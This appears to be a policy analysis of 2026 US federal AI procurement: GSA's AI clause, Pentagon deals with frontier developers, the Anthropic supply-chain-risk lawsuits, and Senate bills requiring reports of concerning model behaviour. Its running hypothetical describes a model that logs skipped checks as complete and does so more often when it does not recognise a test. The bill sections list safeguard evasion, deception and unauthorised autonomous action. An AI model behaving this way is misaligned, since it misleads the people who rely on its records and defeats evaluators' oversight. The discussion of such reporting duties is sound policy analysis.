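In March GSA wanted vendors to supply, on request, "existing commercial documentation or disclosures sufficient to demonstrate compliance". Its examples included system cards, known biases and limitations, "truthfulness concerns", performance metrics, and whatever else an agency needed to monitor the system's risks and complete its impact assessment. These could have covered much safety research, but only if the developer had already written it up for customers. GSA did not ask vendors to create documents or share their laboratory records. It also promised not to disclose confidential documents unless the law specifically required it, so the public and other developers would rarely have seen them.

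GSA's draft clause required vendors to disclose, within 30 days of award, the AI systems used and any changes made to comply with outside rules. It did not require them to disclose training methods. The only methods it asked for, on request, were those for testing compliance with the "unbiased AI" principles. Critics sometimes described the draft as more intrusive than it was. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that vendors would have to disclose training methods within the 30 days, and called this a broad disclosure of potential trade secrets. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) also listed training methods among the draft's demands.

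GSA still responded to the concern. Its June revision kept the requirement to provide documentation on request, such as system cards and descriptions of decision logic, but exempted trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring. The exemption is very probably still in the final clause, because GSA's later changes to the intellectual property terms mostly favoured vendors. Under the final text, the government gains no ownership of a contractor's existing "technical methods" or "know-how", among other materials, even if the contractor improves them while performing the contract.

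According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor shows that it has complied with the final clause through its subcontracts, subcontractors' attestations and records of its due diligence. Where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model, the contractor must also supply guidance, documentation and technical capability. An attestation that a subcontractor can protect government files doesn't show how often its model fails. Under these terms, a developer can satisfy GSA with a compliance file that contains no safety findings.

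### The government's own tests

The final clause lets the government run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Officials can therefore produce their own results even if the vendor does not want to share its research. Hickok's objection that M-26-04 leaves vendors to evaluate themselves has less force against GSA's clause.

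The March draft required the contractor to supply tools that let the government run its benchmarks automatically on the live system. The benchmarks, test data and methods would count as government data, and officials did not have to show them to the vendor. Keeping the tests secret is sensible, since a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them. The government could share the results to help the vendor fix a problem, but it did not have to.

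The right has limits as a source of safety research. The March text applied it to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so evaluators would test the model with its filters and standing instructions in place. Researchers looking for dangerous capabilities often want a version without those protections. Testing also takes staff and money, which a contract clause does not supply. The clause does not require agencies to run tests or pass the results to CAISI.

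If an agency finds a serious fault, it can suspend the model "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", so GSA strengthened this remedy while it relaxed others. The financial penalty is modest. After a termination for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the affected order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order. Because the cap depends on the order's value, a developer that offers agencies a steep discount risks proportionally less.

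### What industry asked for and what it got

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June text. In the FedScoop report *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quoted several of the largest companies, whose main complaint was that GSA had placed duties on firms that could not carry them out. Nvidia argued that the flow-down rules would shut out open models, which anyone can download, because their publishers might never receive government data or deal with an agency. Palantir, which builds platforms that run other companies' models, made the opposite complaint, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how a third party's model behaves. Microsoft was also worried about its role in serving third-party and open models.

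GSA accepted almost all of Nvidia's argument by making the flow-down depend on who handles government data. It also exempted "fully open" models, whose makers publish code and training data as well as weights, from the flow-down of rules on foreign control. It did not exempt models with only public weights, although more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, had signed a July letter urging protection for them.

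Palantir got less of what it wanted. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, saying the agency had no authority to impose it across the government, and GSA refused. The contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, but now has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. GSA also kept the provision that the clause overrides any conflicting commercial terms, though Palantir complained that the clause was incompatible with customary commercial practice.

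The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, commented on both drafts. Its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) addressed the March version. By August it was calling itself the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, and its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the paperwork and to the phrase "processed by" a language model, which could cover a contractor's own office software. The association told GSA that contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality or make a developer reveal as many intermediate steps as the draft required. GSA made concessions on everything except perhaps the paperwork. The final clause excludes contractors' internal systems, requires only reasonable efforts towards factual answers, and limits the account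 of intermediate steps to a summary of what the system records.

Two other trade groups mostly wanted a narrower clause. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT welcomed the June draft's reduced scope and its clarification of who owns the model. In *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), BSA argued that the definition of a language model system was still too broad and that commercial products should be exempt. GSA moved partly the other way. The June draft exempted a model embedded in a word processor, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools in which the model is a material feature.

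### The case for stronger terms

Most of the companies and groups in FedScoop's August report sell to the government or represent firms that do, and they wanted fewer duties. Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had called the "unbiased AI" demand unworkable, by contrast asked for more protection of information that exists only because the government used an AI system and that reveals how the government works. She proposed a test for such information at GSA's listening session in July, and the final clause contains a similar definition. GSA officials also wanted to know how to deal with covert changes that a foreign government might make to a model, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm that summarised the session. Both concerns were about secrecy and espionage, so fully addressing them would not require a developer to share its safety research.

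The Energy Department's clause, with its duties to document failure modes and describe red-teaming, is a better example of what stronger terms might look like, and GSA could have used similar language. The main argument against doing so is that vendors might leave. In response to the March draft, Baker Botts warned that GSA's terms might make its contracts uneconomic for AI companies with little federal revenue and leave the government with less capable suppliers. But the warning was mainly about the draft's claims on intellectual property. A duty to report known failures would burden a developer much less than giving up ownership of improvements to its product.

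Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA's final text had reassured at least some earlier critics, but that there were also worries about how the clause will work in practice.

### The example finding under GSA's clause

Suppose the benefits agency bought its model directly from the developer through GSA, so that the final clause applies in full. The developer's engineer then finds live case files that show checks as complete when they never ran.

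Whether the developer must report this incident depends on the meaning of "integrity". The agency could argue that false entries in its case files damage the integrity of its data, which includes the model's output. The developer could reply that security specialists use the word to mean protection against improper alteration or destruction, and that nobody altered these files after the model wrote them. The developer's reading better fits a clause about safeguarding data, so the 72-hour duty would probably not apply. The false entries do not clearly violate the clause either, since the developer promised only reasonable efforts. M-24-18 would have covered the incident.

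The summary of recorded steps wouldn't help the agency, because the model records the skipped checks as complete and the summary would repeat the error. The seven-day notice wouldn't apply either, because the older version has behaved this way since the agency installed it.

The developer could also keep private its measurements of how differently the model behaves in tests it recognises and in live use. The March draft would have let the agency ask for "limitations" and "truthfulness concerns", but only in existing commercial documents, which did not yet include those measurements. The agency could discover the problem itself by rerunning the checks on finished live cases. At the live rate of 8 cases in 100 with a skipped check, it would expect to find about 40 in 500. The agency owns the files, and the model would have no test to recognise, but the agency would still need a reason to distrust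 records that look complete.

The developer would keep the training method, because it developed the method independently and the final clause protects its technical methods. The outcome could differ if the developer had built the fix specifically for this agency under the contract. GSA's clause reserves custom enhancements for the government's exclusive use, and the March draft expressly barred vendors from using them for anyone else without written permission. A safety fix could then have stayed with one agency while other customers ran the faulty version. The ban on using government data to improve models creates a similar problem, because unless the contract authorised it, the developer could not train a better model on the case files that revealed the fault, even though they are the best evidence of how it occurs in real use.

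### The Schedule refresh and formal rulemaking

The clause became compulsory in new GSA solicitations on 19 October. Companies that already hold Schedule contracts will get it through a refresh followed by a mass modification, which makes the same change to many contracts at once. GSA previewed this refresh, Refresh 34, on 5 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. It scheduled a webinar for 26 October and the refresh for 6 November, so most existing Schedule contracts probably still lacked the clause at the end of October, unless a contracting officer had added it early.

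GSA had not begun formal rulemaking by then either. Its June notice invited comments on a draft and left open whether a deviation or a formal rule would follow, and GSA chose the deviation first. FedScoop reported in early October that the rulemaking had no dates, and MeriTalk still described it as upcoming after 19 October. The process will include another public comment period, when anyone who wants GSA to require safety findings can propose the wording.

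## The Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers

GSA dropped its demand to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose" after industry objected. The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, made much the same demand of its own AI suppliers and kept it. It negotiates directly with frontier developers, so it could also ask them for safety findings, but it has put most of its effort into securing the right to use their models as it likes. When Anthropic refused part of that, the government tried to ban the company from federal work.

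### Four awards in 2025, eight agreements in 2026

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The department may spend much less than that. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" for military, intelligence and office work. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question.

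CDAO called the awards contracts and mentioned using its own purchasing authority, but did not name their legal form. OpenAI's award was almost certainly the other transaction agreement it had signed in June for the same amount. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) described all four as two-year contracts to develop prototypes. Other transaction agreements are usually for prototypes, so the remaining three probably took that form too. If so, their terms were mostly open to negotiation.

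In its announcement, CDAO credited frontier AI companies with pioneering work on the technology's risks but mentioned no duty to share that work with the department. The omission is weak evidence about the agreements' terms, because officials rarely list clauses in a press announcement and may have negotiated a reporting duty without publicising it.

In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The phrase describes how the department may use the technology, and the agreements could also include terms on testing, documentation or incidents. They could be other transaction agreements, ordinary contracts or additions to existing deals, and some of the text may be classified. OMB's purchasing memoranda exempt national security systems, which include classified networks, and the Pentagon's own documentation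 templates came five months after the agreements. What each company must disclose therefore depends largely on what it negotiated.

### What a lawsuit revealed about one developer's terms

Much more is known about Anthropic's terms, because the company sued. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies.

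Those partners accepted Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

Before a new Claude model went into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers ran security tests and independent evaluations. They gave the model prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its behaviour with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations and only responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. Claude Gov also recorded a risk score for prompts, which Anthropic could not read.

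The Pentagon therefore had its own evidence of how the model behaved, and in some respects knew more than the developer. A developer that cannot see prompts may learn of a failure in use only if the department reports it. M-24-18's 72-hour rule was based on the assumption that vendors learn of serious incidents and agencies need to hear about them, but on a closed defence network the department may have to inform the vendor.

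Judge Lin did not describe any clause requiring Anthropic to hand over its own evaluations, document the model's weaknesses or report incidents. She was deciding whether a ban was lawful, so she had no reason to list every term. But the government argued that Anthropic might hide something in a model, which gave both sides an obvious reason to mention any disclosure duty. The omission is therefore slight evidence that the agreement did not include one.

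### The limits Anthropic wanted

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

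Anthropic based its case partly on reliability, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote in January that the limits came from Anthropic's "understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. Anthropic also argued from principle that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

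The Pentagon's position was, in effect, that the law already sets the limits on its use of AI and that suppliers should not add their own. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that month that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the local news site WFMD.

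Michael also gave a practical reason. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. This is probably the Pentagon's best argument, because no commander would want to depend on such a call during an operation. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits.

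Amodei's claims about failure modes were safety findings, or at least rested on them. Judge Lin mentions no request from the department for the tests behind them, although Amodei and Michael may have discussed the evidence in emails she did not describe. The negotiation was about whether Anthropic could restrict use of its models because of what it knew. Hegseth had also left Michael little room to compromise by ordering officials, in a memorandum of 9 January, to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

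### From an ultimatum to a ban

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

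President Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation. He said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on unrelated work.

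Civilian agencies that had not been part of the contract dispute acted within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 allows the Pentagon to exclude suppliers from its national security systems. The other law, Section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

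Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He called Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that it might have biases or backdoors that the department could not see. He said the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a role in approving operations, and took the argument to the press, and when its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. On 4 March, two days after the memorandum's date, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

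### Two lawsuits, two results

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March. The suit in California challenged the Section 3252 designation and the President's and Hegseth's announcements. The suit in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, challenged the FASCSA designation.

Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for public statements protected by the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition of an "adversary" in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. She noted that the government's reasons had changed. In mid-March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation.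 The government later conceded that Anthropic had no such access to deployed models, and instead cited the risk that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Judge Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and said it remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

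The two laws define the risk differently. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He reasoned that because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contractual limits through training, the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The government had given up its claim about access after deployment, but the majority found that Anthropic's training of the model and ability to supply updates were enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills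 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The evidence behind that fear was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Judge Lin's account of what appear to be the same events is milder. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other case, an unnamed executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object. The majority asked only whether the Secretary's judgment was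 reasonable and deferred to him on national security, so weak evidence could be enough.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin pointed to the memorandum's complaints about the press and to the timing of the ban, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The appeals court concluded that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The memorandum supports both readings, since Michael listed the contract terms and the publicity among his reasons. The department also failed to follow the required procedures before the exclusion. The appeals court treated this as harmless, while Judge Lin found similar failures serious.

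Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would leave a contractor to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small basis for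 a prediction.

Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the Section 3252 designation for now, but the FASCSA designation remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's summary. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article, citing CNBC, reported that the military had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

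### What the Pentagon used its purchasing power for

The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept an "any lawful use" term, and most of them seem to have done so. If Hegseth was right that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, the department could obtain the term from several frontier developers at once. His January memorandum required no new statute or formal rulemaking, and he could have used it to make every AI supplier report the serious failures it knew about.

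Michael's own memorandum contained a good argument for asking developers for the results of their safety research. It raised the worry that the department would be operating a black box with hidden biases and unpredictable behaviour, which safety research is supposed to find. Excluding one supplier does not address that worry. Judge Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the models the Pentagon kept pose the same problem. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would address it more directly by requiring defence contractors to report on their models.

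Anthropic's refusal is limited evidence of how developers would respond to a disclosure requirement. The company refused to give up limits that it considered essential, even though it expected a lasting ban to cost it billions of dollars in revenue. A duty to report test results would be a much smaller demand, and Anthropic already publishes safety research and had offered to describe its model's weaknesses to the Pentagon. Another developer might well refuse to share its training methods. The Pentagon's threat to buy elsewhere works only if other suppliers will accept the term, and all of them might object to sharing their training methods.

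The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for a vendor to refuse a contract term, but it probably doesn't cover a refusal to share research. The majority was concerned with what a supplier does to its product, and withholding a test result does not change how the product works. The Pentagon could still argue that a hidden flaw might make a system fail when needed. National Law Review's October analysis warned that agencies might use the law against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. That group is narrower than the group of companies that keep their research private.

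The ruling may also make developers less candid. The majority held Claude's refusals and Anthropic's reading of its own terms against the company, even though Anthropic had been open about the restrictions it built in. A developer deciding whether to tell the Pentagon about a weakness in its model might reasonably worry that the report will later be used as evidence that it is a supply chain risk. A disclosure clause could state that the government will not treat a good-faith report as grounds for exclusion. This protection should cover only the act of reporting, because the department would still need to be able to stop using a model that the report showed to be unsafe.

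### The example finding under the Pentagon's terms

Suppose a defence office uses the model from the example to check claims for military benefits, on a closed network like Claude Gov's. The model still records some skipped checks as complete, and does so more often when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

The developer would probably not discover the incident. In the original case, its engineer found the false records while repairing another fault. Here the developer cannot see prompts, so it would depend on the defence office to notice the problem and report it. A clause requiring the developer to report incidents would therefore achieve little, and a term requiring the department to send failures back to the developer would be more useful. In describing Anthropic's arrangement, Judge Lin mentions only that the company responds to feedback the department chooses to give.

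The department's own tests could miss the result. If its evaluators allowed at most 2 skipped checks in 100 and the model recognised their test cases, it would skip about 1 in 100 and pass. In live use it would skip 8 in 100, four times the limit. The developer knows why the test is misleading, but the public accounts of the 2025 and 2026 agreements describe no duty to tell the evaluators.

Even if the developer warned the department, an "any lawful use" term would prevent the developer from restricting the model to safer work, since checking benefit claims is lawful. Anthropic's usage policy, by contrast, prohibited "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Under a policy like that, a developer could cite its finding to prohibit use of the model for benefit decisions until it had fixed the problem, although on a closed network it would have to rely on the department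 to comply.

The department would receive a model trained with the new method, but not the method itself. Judge Lin explained that Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new one to replace it. If the same were true here, the department would have to test the replacement, and its evaluators would need evidence that the new model really performs the checks. The government told the court that it feared a supplier might tamper with an update, so the department has its own reason to ask how the developer changed the model. If the developer declined to explain, the department could keep the old version or buy from a competitor, but no known term would require the developer to answer.

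## Bills that would make defence contractors report on their models

As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon has not used its agreements to make frontier developers report how their models fail. Two Senate bills from 2026 would require it to do so for some kinds of failure. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, on 2 June. On 29 September she and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The second bill's notification system grew out of the June bill, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The Senate sent both bills to its Armed Services Committee, and neither has become law.

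### Who would report under S. 5601, and when

S. 5601 would apply to companies that hold or are seeking Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or for services that use them. The company and its affiliates must also have spent a combined total of at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or the company must use a model from a developer that spent that much.

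The second condition covers both frontier developers and the firms that build on their models. A software integrator with $100 million in defence work would have to file reports even if it knew little about what the developer's researchers had found. The developer would have to file only if it also held or sought enough defence work. The Pentagon got Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and a developer that sold only this way might fall outside the bill, leaving only its partners to report. The $100 million threshold could also cause disputes. The Pentagon's four awards in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, so a developer might meet the threshold if the ceiling counts but not if only actual spending does.

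The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days from enactment to write the regulations. They would require contractors to describe how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent theft of their models, and to report known or suspected material incidents, such as espionage, unauthorised access or sabotage. A contractor would submit all this with any bid, then certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete, according to Vincent (2026) in the DefenseScoop article *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

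Requiring contractors to report when they bid would give the Pentagon more leverage than GSA's clause gives civilian agencies. The Pentagon would have the reports while it could still choose another supplier, whereas GSA's vendors mostly make their disclosures after winning the contract. The bill would also provide the statutory authority required for the FAR to demand a certificate.

Contractors would also have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights. They would have seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model after discovering that it was material. After receiving a report of an acute risk, the Secretary would have a week to inform the armed services committees of both houses.

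### Evaded safeguards and autonomous actions

The required reports would include past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" AI behaviours, according to Vincent. This item comes closer to a duty to disclose safety findings than anything in the Pentagon's known agreements. Developers see much of this behaviour in their own tests before any customer does, so the item could give the government laboratory results as well as reports of faults that appear in use. The Vanguard USA's short summary, which was based on the published text, mentions neither this item nor the contractor's seven-day notice. The omission probably means little in such a short article, but it does show how much of the bill is about security.

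The stated purpose of the regulations could weaken the item considerably. They are supposed to protect the Pentagon from national security risks "arising from the security practices of such contractors". A model may deceive its users because of how it was trained, even if the developer's security is good, and the developer could argue that the regulations don't cover such behaviour. The Pentagon could answer that Congress would hardly have listed unprompted autonomous actions if it cared only about the company's own security. The Secretary would settle this when writing the regulations, and could define "concerning" very narrowly if mainly worried about spies.

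S. 4656 leaves less room for argument. Section 5 of the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require a contract clause under which developers report "any materially concerning model behavior". The examples are:

- a materially increased capability for cyber offence, and capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons;
- exploitation or evasion of safeguards;
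- deceptive behaviour;
- unauthorised autonomous action;
- automated research in national security fields or towards more powerful AI.

Other behaviour is reportable if it poses a significant risk to national security or to the Pentagon's operations, staff or systems. Developers need not report behaviour they have already disclosed to the Pentagon. The list covers much of what a developer's safety researchers study, including the weapons risks that M-24-18 named and M-26-04 omits.

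The clause would apply to any model the contractor develops, trains, fine-tunes, hosts or provides, whether or not the Pentagon uses it. A developer might therefore have to report what its researchers saw in a model it had never released. The GSA and Energy Department clauses, by contrast, concern the models that agencies buy.

Gillibrand's bill also sets a firmer start for the seven days. Under S. 5601, the period begins when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a company can delay the deadline by putting off that decision. Under S. 4656, it begins when the contractor discovers a behaviour that Pentagon guidance specifies, or one "that a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". The bill requires the Secretary to issue that guidance within 90 days, with examples of reportable incidents.

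S. 4656 also has weak points in its drafting. The clause binds only contractors that supply a "frontier" model, and a model counts as frontier only if the Secretary designates it. If the Secretary designated none, nobody would have to report. The words "materially increased capability for" could also apply to the whole list, not just to cyber offence. On that reading, a developer would have to report a model that had become better at deceiving people, but not one that had always deceived them at the same rate.

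The bill clearly covers other transaction agreements, the form that the Pentagon's 2025 awards probably took. The clause would go into any "contract, task order, delivery order, or other agreement" for AI, and the Pentagon would have 90 days from enactment to add it to existing agreements. The developers would probably have to consent to that change and could ask for something in return.

S. 4656 would also require a senior official to confirm, before the Pentagon deploys a "high-consequence" application such as one that supports lethal targeting, that the department has tested it realistically and documented its known limitations and failure modes. This duty would fall on the Pentagon, not the vendor, but an under secretary who has to sign the approval would have good reason to ask what the developer's own tests had found.

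### Who would see the reports

S. 4656 would require contractors to send their reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael. The Secretary would then pass them to the contracting officer, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the National Security Agency's AI security centre, Cyber Command and a few other offices. Some of these employ people who could use a safety finding, so this improves on GSA's rule that vendors notify the contracting officer. CAISI is not on the list, although the Secretary could add any federal agency. The armed services committees would hear about each incident within seven days.

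The bill does not provide for publication. It directs the Secretary to set up procedures that protect trade secrets, proprietary information and details of vulnerabilities whose release could harm national security. Other developers would not learn about a failure that their own models might share unless the Pentagon chose to warn them.

S. 5601 may be even narrower. The Vanguard USA mentions onward reporting only to Congress, through the Secretary's notices to the two committees and a report within a year. It describes no protection for trade secrets and no duty to inform CAISI. If the bill doesn't protect trade secrets, companies would press the Pentagon to do so in the regulations.

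Section 5 of S. 4656 does not bar the government from using a report against the company that files it. This matters more since the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because Claude had refused some tasks. A developer that reported an evaded safeguard would be reporting to the same office that set out the Pentagon's reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

### The sponsors' reasons and the likely objections

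Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Banks instead said that adversaries were working to steal American technology and that the bill would help the Pentagon "stop insider threats".

Banks explained his concern more fully on 7 October in a letter to Hegseth and Vought. He warned that a malicious insider could reveal how the military uses AI, steal model weights or plant a backdoor, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He cited a former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage in January. Banks wanted the Pentagon to ask developers what counterintelligence measures they have, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control staff access. Nothing in IANS's account of the letter concerns how the models behave. The requirement to report evaded safeguards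 and autonomous actions closely resembles Gillibrand's June bill and is probably her contribution. Negotiators who wanted a shorter bill could remove that requirement and still give Banks most of what he asked for.

S. 5601 also seems to omit the parts of S. 4656 the administration would most dislike. Gillibrand's June bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets, and would restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the subjects of Anthropic's two limits. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* grouped it with bills by Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin that would also limit military AI. Schiff's bill would protect personnel who report AI misuse or safety concerns. If that protection extended to developers' employees, the Pentagon might hear about problems a company had chosen not to report.

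The Vanguard USA quotes no opponent of S. 5601, but some objections are easy to foresee. Palantir could repeat its complaint about GSA's clause, since the bill would make integrators report on models they did not build. The reports would also be dangerous to store, because the spies Banks worries about could use them to learn who can access each developer's weights and how the company vets those people.

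Requiring companies to report with their bids might also discourage testing, and I think this is the objection the regulations would most need to address. A company that tests its models thoroughly would submit a longer list of concerning behaviours than a rival that hardly tests, and officials comparing the two bids might mistake the more careful company for the riskier one. The Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring bidders to describe their tests as well as the results, so that officials could tell whether a short list meant a safe model or a lack of testing.

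### The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027

Either bill's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises defence spending and sets Pentagon policy. Congress often uses it to pass smaller measures that would not get through alone. The act for fiscal 2026 already ordered the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and write it into defence contract rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). But that framework covers cybersecurity and physical security, so a model could meet its requirements and still give false answers.

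The fiscal 2027 act is running late. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the House passed it in July. The Senate committee reported its own version on 15 June, but the bill stalled because Democrats objected to the level of defence spending and the conflict with Iran. Staff began reconciling the two versions in September. By mid-November the four leaders of the armed services committees had not met to negotiate, and a floor vote before December was unlikely, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an article by the law firm Holland & Knight. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defence spending bill together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Holland & Knight still thought enactment likely,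 although Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether President Trump would sign a compromise.

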